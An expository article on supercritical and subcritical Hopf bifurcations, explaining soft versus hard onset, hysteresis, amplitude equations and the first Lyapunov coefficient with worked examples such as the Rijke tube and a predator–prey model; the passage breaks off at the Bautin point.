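# Supercritical and subcritical Hopf bifurcations: soft onset, hard onset and hysteresis

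## What is a Hopf bifurcation?

A Hopf bifurcation occurs when a steady system starts to oscillate, with no outside vibration driving it, as an outside setting passes a threshold. Small disturbances die away before the threshold but grow into an oscillation past it. The phenomenon takes its name from a 1942 paper by Eberhard Hopf. *Commentary*, Golubitsky and Rabinowitz's introduction to that paper, lists applications that include vortices behind an obstacle in a stream, the flutter of panels, convection in mixed fluids, and the rise and fall of predator and prey populations.

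The oscillation can begin in two ways. In a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, or soft onset, it grows continuously from zero and shrinks back to zero as the setting returns to the threshold. In a subcritical one, or hard onset, no small stable oscillation exists past the threshold, so the system jumps to a distant state, often a large oscillation. Moving the setting slightly back across the threshold may then leave that oscillation running at nearly full size.

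### A tube that hums

In 1859 the physicist Pieter Rijke found that hot metal gauze in the lower half of an upright, open tube makes the tube sound loudly. *Rijke tube* (Manoj, Pawar and colleagues, 2022) reviews the device as a model oscillator. Many laboratories now use a horizontal version, with a blower or compressor to supply the air flow and a heated wire mesh a quarter of the way along. *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2026) uses a duct 1 m long and 92 mm square in cross-section. A direct-current supply heats the mesh, air flows at a steady 100 standard litres a minute, and a sensor measures the pressure.

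The tube hums even though the current and the air supply are steady. Any faint sound wave in the tube moves air back and forth across the mesh, so the mesh gives off slightly more heat at some moments of the cycle than at others. Lord Rayleigh worked out that heat strengthens the wave if it arrives while the air is most compressed and weakens it if it arrives while the air is most expanded. The hum starts when the heat adds energy to the wave faster than the wave loses it.

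Jenkins (2011) calls a motion a self-oscillation if it controls the timing of the push it gets from a steady source of power. In resonance, by contrast, the outside force already has its own rhythm.

The control parameter is the heater power, which an experimenter varies from outside. The state is whatever one must know to predict what the tube does next at a given power. Strictly, that is the pressure and velocity of the air at every point, but near the threshold two numbers are enough, for instance the deviation of the pressure at the sensor and its rate of change. Plotting one against the other shows the state as a moving point in a plane. The origin is the rest state, in which air still flows through the tube but nothing oscillates, so the tube is silent. The rest state is stable if the point returns to the origin after every small enough disturbance. A dying tone then traces an inward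 spiral.

A steady hum traces a closed loop, once round per cycle. If the loop is isolated, with no other closed loops beside it, it is a limit cycle. A frictionless pendulum has no limit cycle, because it has loops of every size and a nudge moves it from one to another. A stable limit cycle attracts nearby motions, so a humming tube returns to its old loudness after a small disturbance. An unstable limit cycle repels them, so it does not appear in an ordinary run.

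The basin of attraction of a state is the set of starting points from which the system ends up in that state. A tube can have two basins at the same heater power, one for silence and one for the hum, separated by an unstable limit cycle. A disturbance that stays inside this cycle dies out and a larger one grows into the hum, so the size of the cycle is the threshold amplitude.

### The linear test

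Suppose the state x changes at a rate f(x, α), where α is the control parameter and x = 0 is the rest state. Close to rest, f is approximately x multiplied by a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries are the partial derivatives of f with respect to x at x = 0. The eigenvalues of this matrix determine how small deviations from rest evolve. A real eigenvalue gives growth or decay without oscillation. A complex pair μ ± iω gives an oscillation with angular frequency ω whose amplitude changes as e^(μt), so it decays if μ is negative and grows if μ is positive.

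Manoj and colleagues illustrate the two cases with a mass on a spring, mx″ + cx′ + kx = 0, taking m = 1 and k = 10. With a friction coefficient of c = 0.2, the eigenvalues are −0.1 ± 3.16i and the amplitude shrinks by about 18% each cycle. With c = −0.2, the friction term adds energy, so the eigenvalues are +0.1 ± 3.16i and the amplitude grows by about 22% each cycle. Raising the heater power in the tube has a similar effect to lowering c.

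A Hopf bifurcation happens where the pair crosses from negative to positive real part. Yuri Kuznetsov sets out the exact conditions in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Hopf bifurcation*:

- At the critical value of the parameter, the Jacobian has a single pair of purely imaginary eigenvalues, ±iω₀ with ω₀ above zero, and no others on the imaginary axis.
- The real part μ passes through zero at non-zero speed as the parameter changes.
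- A further number, the first Lyapunov coefficient, is not zero.

Under these conditions, exactly one limit cycle branches off from the rest state as the rest state changes stability. The condition on speed rules out, for example, a pair of eigenvalues that touches the imaginary axis and turns back, which would leave the rest state stable on both sides. Golubitsky and Rabinowitz note that degenerate cases, where the speed or the deciding coefficient is zero, can have several periodic solutions at one parameter value. If the system starts from a stable rest state, all the remaining eigenvalues have negative real parts. The motions associated with them die away, leaving motion on a two-dimensional surface called the centre manifold, which is why two numbers were enough for the tube.

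The linear test determines the Hopf point, which is the parameter value where μ = 0, and the starting frequency, which corresponds to a period of 2π/ω₀. This frequency applies to an oscillation of vanishingly small amplitude. A fully grown oscillation, such as the 162.8 Hz tone that Manoj and colleagues show, may have a different frequency.

The test cannot determine how loud the hum becomes. Doubling any solution of a linear equation gives another solution, so the equation cannot single out one amplitude. As Jenkins points out, it gives only exponential growth, and the nonlinear terms are needed to find where the growth stops. Under the linear equation, the spring with c = −0.2 would be moving about 20,000 times as far after fifty swings as at the start.

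Nor can the test settle whether a small stable oscillation exists at all. Take the pair of equations

x₁′ = λx₁ − x₂, x₂′ = x₁ + λx₂,

which have eigenvalues λ ± i. At λ = 0 every solution except rest is a circle, and no circle is isolated. Now add a pull toward the origin that grows with the cube of the distance. A small stable limit cycle appears for λ just above zero. Turn the pull into a push of the same strength, and there is instead an unstable limit cycle for λ just below zero, with nothing stable near the origin once λ is positive. All three systems have the same eigenvalues at every λ, hence the same threshold and the same starting frequency. An engineer who has measured only how fast tiny disturbances grow or fade knows where the onset will come, but not which kind it will be. The first Lyapunov coefficient decides that, and it depends on the curvature of f, which the linear test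 discards.

### Turning the knob up and then down

Imagine raising the heater power in small steps and waiting at each one until the sound has settled. This is a quasi-static sweep.

With a soft onset, the tube is silent up to the Hopf point. Just past it, a faint, steady tone begins, and it gets a little louder with each further increase in power. As the power is reduced, the tone gets quieter through the same levels and fades out at about the power where it began. Manoj and colleagues describe nearly the same amplitudes in both directions.

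With a hard onset, the tube is also silent up to the Hopf point, and until then the observer may notice no difference from a soft onset. One more small increase in power then starts a tone that grows until it is loud. No power setting just past the Hopf point gives a steady faint tone. When the power is turned back down, the tone continues below the Hopf point and stops abruptly at a lower power, the fold point, where the stable limit cycle of the loud tone meets the unstable one and both vanish.

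The bistable range lies between the fold point and the Hopf point. In this range, silence and the loud tone are both stable, so the power setting alone does not determine whether the tube sounds. Whether it sounds also depends on whether the experimenter raised the power from below the range or lowered it from above. This dependence is called hysteresis, and waiting longer at each step would not remove it. The same tube can show soft or hard onset, depending on how much air flows through it.

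The prefixes "super" and "sub" refer to the side of the threshold on which the small limit cycle lies, not to how violent the oscillation is. A supercritical bifurcation has a stable small cycle above the critical value, and a subcritical one has an unstable small cycle below it. The theory behind the eigenvalue conditions is local, so in the subcritical case it guarantees only the small unstable cycle. The large stable oscillation further out, and the fold point that ends it, depend on the rest of the system's nonlinearity. A different system with the same local behaviour might have no large limit cycle and end up somewhere else.

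### From limit cycles to Hopf's theorem

Henri Poincaré introduced the limit cycle in the 1880s, in work on curves defined by differential equations. *Poincaré's forgotten conferences on wireless telegraphy* (Ginoux and Petitgirard, 2014) describes lectures from 1908 in which he applied it to the singing arc, an electric arc that turns direct current into a steady oscillation and served as an early radio transmitter. He argued that sustained oscillations correspond to closed curves, and that such a curve represents a stable regime only if neighbouring solutions spiral back onto it. He also derived an inequality as a condition for stability, which Ginoux and Petitgirard equate with a condition from two decades later. This seems to give him too much credit, because the inequality follows from an energy balance that every periodic motion of the circuit satisfies, stable or not. His argument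 about stability therefore depends on the spiralling condition.

Radio engineers observed the hard onset in oscillators built with triodes, vacuum tubes that amplify a signal and can feed part of it back to themselves. In 1922 Edward Appleton and Balthasar van der Pol reported that one can adjust such a circuit so that its rest state is stable but an impulse sets it oscillating. Slowly changing a parameter of the circuit then produces what van der Pol called "oscillation hysteresis" in his 1934 survey in the *Proceedings of the Institute of Radio Engineers*. He explained there that a cubic formula for the tube's current is enough to describe an oscillator that starts by itself, but hysteresis requires a fifth-degree term. With that term, small oscillations can meet a positive resistance and die out, while a big enough impulse carries the circuit to voltages where the resistance is negative,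 and the oscillation grows until the fifth-degree term stops it. According to van der Pol, the 1922 paper confirmed all this by experiment. Historians quoted in Ginoux and Letellier's *Van der Pol and the history of relaxation oscillations* (2014) remember the 1922 paper instead for an early form of the van der Pol equation.

The words "soft" and "hard" come from this engineering tradition, where they described how an oscillator's "self-excitation" starts. The mechanics paper *Energy Problems of Self–induced …* uses the old definitions, where any small disturbance starts the vibration in a soft system, but only a sufficiently large one does in a hard system. These definitions describe the response to disturbances at a fixed setting, whereas "soft onset" and "hard onset" describe what happens as the setting changes. The two usages are consistent because an oscillator that needs a large disturbance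 to start is in its bistable range.

In a 1928 talk and a three-page note in 1929, Aleksandr Andronov, a doctoral student in Moscow, connected the mathematics to radio sets by stating that self-oscillations (Andronov's term) correspond to Poincaré's stable limit cycles. The link was less obvious then than it is now. Van der Pol had published a drawing of such a closed curve in 1926 but, according to Ginoux (2015) in *Self-Excited Oscillations*, recognised it as a limit cycle only in 1930, after reading Andronov's note. By 1937, a textbook by Andronov, Vitt and Khaikin covered both the birth of the cycle and its stability for systems of two variables.

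Hopf's 1942 paper proved the result for any finite number of variables. Its first theorem establishes that the eigenvalue crossing produces a family of periodic solutions. The second relates their stability to the side of the crossing on which they appear. If the rest state was stable before the crossing, supercritical solutions are stable and subcritical ones are unstable. Hopf wrote of the first theorem, "I scarcely think that there is anything new" in it (translated by Golubitsky and Rabinowitz), and credited the methods to Poincaré. Some authors therefore call the bifurcation the Andronov–Hopf or Poincaré–Andronov–Hopf bifurcation. Many years later, Hopf could not recall what had led to the paper, though its text mentions periodic vortices in fluid flow. The 1942 theorem does not cover fluids, including the air in a heated tube, because describing them requires infinitely many variables.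 Mathematicians extended it to such systems in the 1970s, starting with the equations of fluid motion.

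## Why does one kind grow smoothly and the other jump?

The linear test gives the growth rate of a vanishingly small oscillation. The kind of onset depends on how that growth rate changes as the oscillation gets bigger. If it falls, the oscillation stops growing at a size that is small just past the Hopf point. If it rises, the oscillation keeps growing until some other effect stops it at a much larger size.

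### An equation for the amplitude

The two numbers that describe the state near the Hopf point can be the distance r from rest, which is the amplitude of the oscillation, and the angle around the loop, which is its phase. Crawford's *Introduction to bifurcation theory* (1991) explains that, after a change of coordinates that makes the small loops circular, the amplitude obeys

r′ = μr + ar³ + terms in r⁵, r⁷ and so on.

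Here μ is the real part of the critical pair of eigenvalues. It rises with the heater power and passes through zero at the Hopf point, so it can serve as the control parameter. The phase does not appear in the equation, so one can solve for the amplitude without knowing where the oscillation is in its cycle. Even powers of r are missing because replacing r by −r amounts to shifting the phase by half a turn. The equation must keep its form under that replacement, and an r² term would change it.

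Physicists call this an amplitude equation. Lev Landau proposed one in 1944 for disturbances in a fluid, and others derived it from the equations of fluid motion in 1960. Dividing it by r gives the growth rate at each size:

r′/r = μ + ar² + …

The linear test gives only μ. The coefficient a, which has the same sign as the first Lyapunov coefficient, determines whether growth slows down or speeds up as a small oscillation gets bigger.

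### Soft onset: the square-root law

If a is negative, one can choose the units of r so that a = −1, and ignore the higher terms while r is small:

r′ = μr − r³.

Below the Hopf point both terms shrink the oscillation, so every disturbance dies out. Above it, the growth rate μ − r² is positive when r is less than √μ and negative when r is greater. Smaller oscillations therefore grow, and larger ones shrink, towards a stable limit cycle of amplitude √μ. The amplitude is 0.1 at μ = 0.01 and 0.2 at μ = 0.04.

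Under this square-root law, the amplitude is continuous but rises steeply at first. Raising μ from 0 to 0.01 adds as much amplitude as raising it from 0.01 to 0.04. The square of the amplitude increases linearly with μ, and extending that line down to zero amplitude is a convenient way to locate the Hopf point from measurements.

Each value of μ has only one stable amplitude. At μ = 0.04, for example, oscillations that start at amplitudes of 0.001 and 1 both end up at 0.2. A quasi-static sweep therefore traces the same curve in both directions.

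The sweep has to be very slow near the threshold, because a small deviation from the settled amplitude shrinks as e^(−2μt), and this decay slows as μ approaches zero. At μ = 0 the decay is slower than exponential. The amplitude takes 150 units of time to fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and another 600 to halve again.

A soft onset can also be steep enough to look like a jump. In *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026) discuss systems in which one variable changes much faster than another. Their small oscillations occur only over a tiny range of the control parameter, and the system soon moves rapidly to a large oscillation. The paper counts this rapid move as tipping whether the bifurcation is supercritical or subcritical. The square-root law still holds within the tiny range, but an experimenter could easily step across it.

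### Hard onset: nothing to catch the motion

If a is positive, the same choice of units gives

r′ = μr + r³.

In the subcritical case, the growth rate μ + r² is zero at r = √(−μ) below the Hopf point. Smaller oscillations shrink and larger ones grow, so the limit cycle at this radius is unstable and its size is the threshold amplitude. At μ = −0.04 the threshold is 0.2, so a disturbance of 0.19 dies out and one of 0.21 grows.

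The threshold also follows a square-root law, shrinking to zero as μ rises to the Hopf point. *Global bifurcations and basin geometry of the nonlinear non-Hermitian skin effect* (2026) derives the same law in a model of waves that build up at one edge of a system. The square of the unstable cycle's amplitude is proportional to the distance below the Hopf point, with small corrections further away.

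At μ = 0 the unstable cycle has shrunk to the rest state, and from this value of μ upward the growth rate is positive at every amplitude above zero. According to the equation, an oscillation that starts at amplitude 0.1 at the Hopf point becomes infinitely large after 50 units of time. The sound in a real tube stays finite, so the equation must stop being valid before then. It leaves out the terms in r⁵ and above, which are negligible only while r is small.

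Van der Pol needed a fifth-degree term for his triode circuits for the same reason. *Coherent structures and bifurcation analysis in a toxin-driven plant-herbivore model* (2026) likewise calls for fifth-order terms to approximate the large oscillations in its subcritical case. The simplest version, which Kartofelev (2024) uses in *Lecture notes #7 Nonlinear Dynamics*, is

r′ = μr + r³ − r⁵.

The growth rate is now μ + r² − r⁴. It rises with amplitude up to r = 0.71, where it is μ + 0.25, and falls after that. Setting it to zero gives a quadratic equation for r², with the solutions

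r² = (1 ± √(1 + 4μ))/2.

The plus sign gives a large stable cycle and the minus sign a smaller unstable one. Both exist for μ between −0.25 and 0. Above this range only the stable cycle remains, and below it the square root has no real value, so no cycle exists.

### Round the hysteresis loop

Suppose the system starts at rest at μ = −0.3 and the experimenter raises μ slowly to 0.05, then lowers it again. The amplitudes are as follows.

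| μ | Threshold amplitude | Settled amplitude, μ rising | Settled amplitude, μ falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | no disturbance is enough | 0 | 0 |
| −0.20 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.85 |
| −0.10 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.94 |
| −0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | any disturbance is enough | 1.02 | 1.02 |

As μ increases, the amplitude stays at zero until μ = 0 and then jumps to 1, although the large cycle has existed since μ = −0.25.

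"Jump" refers to the change in settled amplitude; the oscillation still takes time to grow. At μ = 0.01, an oscillation that starts at 0.001 needs about 426 units of time to reach 0.1, but only about 36 more to reach 0.9. For most of that time, an observer would hear a faint tone slowly getting louder, much as in a soft onset. In a soft onset with the same μ, however, its amplitude would level off at 0.1.

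As μ decreases from 0, the amplitude falls from 1 to 0.94 at μ = −0.1, 0.85 at μ = −0.2 and 0.71 at the fold point, μ = −0.25, where the oscillation collapses to rest. About half of this decline happens in the last fifth of the range, so the amplitude gives little sign of the collapse until μ is close to the fold point.

The fold point lies at μ = −0.25 because the growth rate is at most μ + 0.25. When μ is below this value, oscillations of every size shrink. Exactly at the fold point, the two cycles have merged into one that attracts motions from outside and repels those inside. Slightly below it, the decay still slows near r = 0.71. At μ = −0.2501 the oscillation stays near that amplitude for roughly 300 units of time, so an experimenter who does not wait long enough would record the collapse at too low a value of μ.

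Within the bistable range, the disturbance needed to start the oscillation gets smaller as μ rises. At μ = −0.1, a disturbance below 0.34 dies out and one above it grows to 0.94. At μ = −0.01, close to the Hopf point, the threshold is only 0.10. A system exposed to random disturbances may therefore leave the rest state before μ reaches zero.

A loop in a recorded sweep does not prove that two states are stable at the same setting. A soft onset can also produce a loop if the sweep is too fast, because the amplitude lags behind μ and the upward and downward curves separate near the threshold. In *Limit Cycles in a Photonic Dimer with Tuneable Non-Hermitian Interactions*, Peters, Schnorrenberg and colleagues (2026) found both cases in a model of two coupled condensates of light in a dye-filled cavity. They had measured limit cycles in the laboratory, but they simulated the sweeps because the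 oscillations expected in the relevant range were too fast for their detectors.

At a wavelength setting of 586 nm, the simulated sweeps showed a weak hysteresis loop, but each pump rate within it had only one state, either oscillating or steady. Peters and colleagues attributed this loop to the slow response of the dye molecules. At 588 nm, both states occurred at the same pump rate, and noise switched the system between them. Checking for both states at one fixed setting is a better test than the loop alone, because a slow response can produce a loop but not lasting coexistence.

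### How large is the jump, and how wide the loop?

The loop above has a width of 0.25 and a jump of 1 only because both coefficients were set to 1. In general,

r′ = μr + ar³ − br⁵,

where the size of a and b depends on the nonlinearity of the system. With both positive, the same algebra gives:

- a jump at μ = 0 to the amplitude √(a/b);
- a fold point at μ = −a²/(4b);
- a collapse at the fold point from the amplitude √(a/(2b)).

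In *Geometry- and topology-controlled synchronization phase transition on manifolds*, Tian (2026) obtains equivalent formulas for large groups of oscillators that synchronize. The amplitude just before the collapse is about 71% of the amplitude just after the jump, whatever a and b are.

As a gets smaller, the width of the loop shrinks much faster than the jump. With b = 1, reducing a from 1 to 0.1 lowers the jump from 1 to 0.32, which is still easy to notice, but cuts the width of the loop from 0.25 to 0.0025. For fixed b, the width is proportional to the fourth power of the jump, so halving the jump makes the loop sixteen times narrower. A weakly subcritical system therefore has a small jump and an extremely narrow loop.

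Such a system is hard to tell from a supercritical one. Suppose an experimenter moves μ from −0.005 to 0.005 in a single step, then back again. With a = 0.1, the amplitude goes from 0 to 0.37 and returns to 0. With a = −0.1, where the onset is soft, it goes from 0 to 0.19 and returns to 0. Both records show an abrupt change and no hysteresis.

Kartofelev suggests identifying the kind of bifurcation with a quick computer test that checks whether a small stable cycle appears just past the threshold and shrinks back to zero when the parameter is reversed. The example shows how fine the parameter steps may need to be. If the test finds no hysteresis loop, there could still be one too narrow for those steps to detect.

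At a = 0, between the two kinds, the fifth-order term alone limits the growth and the amplitude is (μ/b)^(1/4), so doubling the amplitude takes a sixteenfold increase in μ. With b = 1, the amplitude is 0.1 at μ = 0.0001 and 0.32 at μ = 0.01. The onset is still continuous and has no hysteresis, but it is much steeper than under the square-root law.

These formulas are most reliable when a is small compared with b, because the jump then ends at a small amplitude, where omitting the terms in r⁷ and above causes little error. When a is not small, the equation still correctly describes a loop with two stable branches and an unstable one between them, provided that the system has a large limit cycle. Its numerical predictions are less reliable, however. For example, the loudness of a strongly subcritical tube just before it falls silent need not be exactly 71% of its loudness at the jump.

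### The same equation without an oscillation

Nothing in the argument about r used the fact that the system oscillates. Dropping the phase and letting the variable take either sign gives

x′ = μx − x³.

In a supercritical pitchfork bifurcation, one steady state loses its stability as the parameter μ passes zero, and two new ones branch off at +√μ and −√μ. For example, a thin straight strip pressed from both ends stays straight up to a certain load, then bows to the left or right, further as the load increases. The lecture notes *Hopf bifurcations* describe the Hopf bifurcation as behaving like a pitchfork in r. However, an oscillation can start with any phase, while the strip can bow in only two directions.

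Hard onset can also occur without oscillation. In the system x′ = μx + x³ − x⁵, as μ increases, the state leaves x = 0 at μ = 0 and settles at +1 or −1. When μ is lowered again, the state returns to zero only at μ = −0.25, from +0.71 or −0.71. At μ = −0.1, disturbances from zero smaller than about 0.34 die out, while larger ones carry the system to a nonzero steady state. A system that never oscillates can therefore have a smooth or an abrupt onset, a threshold for disturbances, and hysteresis, so an abrupt change with hysteresis is not evidence of a Hopf bifurcation.

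However, the pitchfork is more fragile. Crawford explains that it requires a symmetry between x and −x, and that a slight asymmetry breaks it up. For example, adding a constant 0.001 to the soft equation gives x = 0.01 at μ = −0.1 and x = 0.1 at μ = 0, so x grows gradually with no definite threshold. An asymmetry can even produce hysteresis that the symmetric system did not have.

The Hopf bifurcation needs no such symmetry in the original system. The amplitude equation has no preferred phase because the change of coordinates removes the effects that depend on where in the cycle the oscillation is. A small change to the tube may shift the Hopf point slightly but does not blur it.

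In systems without special symmetries, Hobden and colleagues therefore list only two ways that changing one parameter typically makes a stable rest state give way to a distant one. One is the subcritical Hopf bifurcation. The other is a fold of steady states, where the rest state meets an unstable steady state and both vanish, much as the two cycles do at the fold point above.

### Where the comparison with phase transitions holds

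Physicists distinguish two kinds of phase transition in a similar way. In a second-order transition, a quantity grows continuously from zero, as magnetisation does when iron cools through its critical temperature. In a first-order transition, such as the freezing of water, the state changes abruptly. Landau's theory describes both with a free energy, which the material tends to minimise.

The amplitude equation has the same form. It can be written as r′ = −dV/dr, with

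V = −μr²/2 − ar⁴/4 + br⁶/6,

so r moves like a ball rolling downhill through thick syrup. With a soft onset, the valley at r = 0 turns into a hilltop at μ = 0 and a new valley moves outward from it. With a hard onset, the bistable range has one valley at rest and another at the large oscillation, and the threshold amplitude is the top of the ridge between them.

The laser is the best-known case. According to *Multiple Thresholds and Many-Atom Dynamics in the Cavity QED Microlaser*, DeGiorgio and Scully in 1970 first compared a laser near threshold in detail with a second-order transition. The microlaser paper also reports jumps in the device's light that correspond to a first-order transition.

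Despite the shared mathematics, the two systems differ in where the change takes place. In a material at equilibrium, random thermal motion eventually carries the system into the deeper valley, so the transition has one definite temperature. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point, but only until ice happens to form. For the equation with a = b = 1, the two valleys are equally deep at μ = −0.1875, but a noise-free oscillator does not switch between them there, however long the experimenter waits. It jumps up at μ = 0 and collapses at μ = −0.25, because it responds only to the slope where it is and not to the relative depth of the valleys.

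When noise is strong, comparing the valleys' depths can become meaningful again. *Toward a Thermodynamic Framework for Dissipative Solitons* (2026) describes a theory by Gordon, Fischer and Gat of lasers that emit short pulses when their many frequencies lock together. The state depends on a parameter γ, which measures the laser's nonlinearity relative to its noise. A second valley, for the pulsed state, appears at γ = 4 but becomes the deeper one only at about 4.91. According to the paper, such a calculation does not prove that a laser undergoes an equilibrium transition.

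A strict phase transition is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. In the theory of pulsed lasers, a finite number of components N spreads the jump over a range proportional to 1/N. *Quantum density matrix theory for a laser without adiabatic elimination of the population inversion* (2022) finds that light rises sharply but continuously in large systems, and that single-atom cases have no clear threshold. By contrast, a Hopf bifurcation is perfectly sharp with just two variables, as long as there is no noise.

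For a supercritical Hopf bifurcation in a noise-free system with a few variables, the exponent in the square-root law is exactly one half in the limit as μ approaches zero. In many magnets and fluids, fluctuations change the corresponding exponent from one half to roughly one third close to the critical point.

The free energy may have no counterpart outside the equation for r. Hobden and colleagues point out that the Hopf bifurcation, unlike the fold of steady states, has no such potential. A system that always moves downhill cannot return to where it started, so it cannot cycle. The landscape V exists only because the phase drops out and leaves r as the only variable.

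When several oscillations interact, even the equations for their amplitudes may not follow from a potential. *Rare transitions between collective states in an active fluid* (2026) derives amplitude equations for a fluid of self-propelled particles. These equations follow from a potential where the fluid has a pitchfork bifurcation, but not where it has a Hopf bifurcation with several modes. Without a potential, one cannot compare valley depths to tell which of two coexisting states noise would favour.

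## What decides which kind a system has?

An oscillation grows when it takes in more energy during each cycle than it loses. Its growth rate is proportional to this surplus divided by the oscillation's energy. The onset is therefore soft if this ratio falls as the oscillation gets bigger, and hard if it rises.

The surplus as a share of the oscillation's energy is a better guide than the surplus alone, which increases with amplitude even in a linear system. Doubling the amplitude of a linear oscillation quadruples its energy, its gains and its losses, so the share stays the same. Only nonlinearity can make the share change with amplitude. In the heated tube, suppose the losses quadruple when the pressure swings double. The share then falls if the part of the heat fluctuation in phase with the pressure less than doubles, and rises if it more than doubles.

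### An oscillator with either kind of onset

A mass on a spring, with friction that depends on its position x, can show both cases:

x″ − (μ + cx² − x⁴)x′ + x = 0.

Friction is negative and adds energy where the bracket is positive, and it removes energy where the bracket is negative. With c = −1, the energy input weakens as soon as the system moves away from the centre. With c = +1, it strengthens with distance from the centre until the x⁴ term reverses the increase.

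The energy is (x² + x′²)/2, and it changes at the rate (μ + cx² − x⁴)x′². If the bracket is small, the motion over one cycle is close to x = r cos t, with velocity x′ = −r sin t. Averaged over the cycle, x′² is r²/2, x²x′² is r⁴/8 and x⁴x′² is r⁶/16. The energy is r²/2, which changes at the rate rr′, so dividing by r gives

r′ = μr/2 + cr³/8 − r⁵/16.

The real part of the eigenvalues is μ/2 here, so the Hopf point is at μ = 0 for any c. At μ = 0.02, the energy of a tiny oscillation grows by about 13% per cycle. At amplitude 0.2, this gain falls to 6% with c = −1 and rises to 19% with c = +1.

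With c = −1, growth stops at r² = √(1 + 8μ) − 1, which is close to r = 2√μ when μ is small. At μ = 0.01 the amplitude is 0.198, compared with 0.2 from the square-root law. With c = +1, the limit cycles satisfy r² = 1 ± √(1 + 8μ). As μ increases through 0, the amplitude jumps to √2. If μ then decreases, the large oscillation lasts until μ = −1/8, where its amplitude is 1. At μ = −0.05, between these two thresholds, a disturbance of amplitude 0.4 dies out and one of 0.5 grows to 1.33.

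Averaging assumes that the amplitude changes little within a cycle. This holds for small oscillations near the Hopf point, so the sign of the r³ term is reliable. It holds less well at amplitude √2, where the bracket reaches −2 at the ends of the swing. The values √2 and −1/8 are therefore approximate. They become exact only if the bracket is multiplied by a small factor, in the limit as that factor goes to zero.

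### The first Lyapunov coefficient

Most systems have more than two variables and no obvious formula for the energy. The general method first reduces them to a two-dimensional surface, the centre manifold. The oscillation keeps driving the other variables through the nonlinear terms, so they settle at values roughly proportional to the square of its amplitude instead of decaying to zero. The surface is therefore curved, and ignoring the curvature can give a wrong answer. Kuznetsov's *Elements of Applied Bifurcation Theory* gives an example where a flat approximation leads to the wrong conclusion about the stability of an equilibrium.

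His formula for the first Lyapunov coefficient takes the curvature into account without requiring a change of variables. At the Hopf point, expand the rate of change f in powers of the deviation x from rest:

f(x) = Ax + ½B(x, x) + ⅙C(x, x, x) + …

The coefficient is then

l₁ = (1/2ω₀) Re[⟨p, C(q, q, q̄)⟩ − 2⟨p, B(q, A⁻¹B(q, q̄))⟩ + ⟨p, B(q̄, (2iω₀I − A)⁻¹B(q, q))⟩].

The symbols have these meanings:

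- A is the Jacobian, and ±iω₀ are its critical eigenvalues.
- B holds the second derivatives of f at rest. Component i of B(x, y) is the sum of (∂²fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ)xⱼyₖ over all j and k. C does the same with third derivatives and three vectors.
- q is a complex vector with Aq = iω₀q. Its real and imaginary parts span the plane of a very small oscillation.
- p satisfies Aᵀp = −iω₀p, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The product ⟨p, v⟩, the sum of p̄ᵢvᵢ, extracts the part of v that lies along q, provided that p is scaled so that ⟨p, q⟩ = 1.
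- A bar marks the complex conjugate, I is the identity matrix and Re means the real part.

The term with C is the direct effect of the cubic terms. The other two describe the effect of the quadratic terms acting twice. The quadratic terms first shift the average position of the oscillation, by an amount that A⁻¹B(q, q̄) determines, and add a component at twice the frequency, which appears in the last term. Both changes then interact with the original oscillation, again through the quadratic terms, and speed up or slow down its growth.

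As Kuznetsov notes, the size of l₁ depends on the scale chosen for q, but its sign does not.

His predator–prey example shows the two effects competing. With N for prey and P for predators, both in scaled units, the equations are

N′ = sN(1 − N) − kNP/(h + N), P′ = −dP + kNP/(h + N).

Here s is the growth rate of the prey, d the death rate of the predators, k their maximum feeding rate, and h the amount of prey at which they feed at half that rate. Multiplying both equations by h + N removes the fractions and changes the speed of the motion but not its path. If k is greater than d, the steady state in which both species survive loses stability as h falls below (k − d)/(k + d).

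At this point the cubic terms contribute −3sk²d²/(2ω₀) to l₁ and the quadratic terms contribute +sk²d²/(2ω₀). The total, −sk²d²/ω₀, is negative for every choice of s, k and d, so the onset is always soft. For example, with s = 1, k = 2 and d = 1, the Hopf point is at h = 1/3 and the contributions are −15.6 and +5.2. Just below h = 1/3, the two populations settle into small cycles around N = 1/3 and P = 2/9.

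### Why quadratic terms count

In the predator–prey model the quadratic terms favour a hard onset but lose to the cubic ones. They can also decide the matter alone. Kuznetsov (2010), in *Bifurcation Phenomena*, analyses an equation with no cubic terms at all,

x″ = −x + αx′ + x² + xx′ + x′²,

and finds l₁ = +1/4, so the onset is hard.

The term xx′ feeds in energy when x is positive and removes it when x is negative. In a symmetric swing, these effects cancel. But x² and x′² both push towards positive x, and an oscillation of amplitude r shifts its centre by about r² in that direction. The mass then gains more energy at positive x than it loses at negative x. The shift alone would raise the growth rate by r²/2, but the component at twice the frequency lowers it by r²/4, leaving a net rise of r²/4.

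Adding cubic friction, −kx²x′ with k positive, to the right-hand side can only remove energy. It lowers the growth rate by kr²/8, so the coefficient becomes l₁ = 1/4 − k/8. At k = 1, l₁ is still positive and the onset is still hard, although the cubic term alone would make it soft.

For two variables, Das, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2013), in *Super-Critical and Sub-Critical Hopf bifurcations in two and three dimensions*, rederive the standard criterion in terms of ordinary partial derivatives. If x′ = μx − y + f(x, y) and y′ = x + μy + g(x, y), where f and g contain only nonlinear terms, the coefficient of r³ is one sixteenth of

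fₓₓₓ + fₓᵧᵧ + gₓₓᵧ + gᵧᵧᵧ + fₓᵧ(fₓₓ + fᵧᵧ) − gₓᵧ(gₓₓ + gᵧᵧ) − fₓₓgₓₓ + fᵧᵧgᵧᵧ.

(The version in the paper has a misprinted subscript.) Quadratic terms enter l₁ only as products of two second derivatives, so reversing the signs of all of them leaves the kind of onset unchanged. But reversing only one may change it. In the equation above, replacing xx′ with −xx′ changes l₁ from +1/4 to −1/4.

Quadratic terms can also produce a soft onset in larger systems. Kuznetsov's textbook treats a feedback controller, y‴ + αy″ + βy′ + y(1 − y) = 0, whose only nonlinear term is y². The rest state y = 0 loses stability as α falls below 1/β, and l₁ is negative for every positive β.

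### Where one kind turns into the other

In the example above, the effects cancel and l₁ = 0 when the cubic friction has strength k = 2. A Hopf bifurcation with l₁ = 0 requires both α = 0 and k = 2, so in a plane of two control parameters it normally happens only at isolated points. Such a point is called a Bautin point, after Nikolai Bautin, or a generalised Hopf bifurcation.

Near a Bautin point, Kuznetsov reduces the amplitude equation to

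r′ = r(β₁ + β₂r² ± r⁴).

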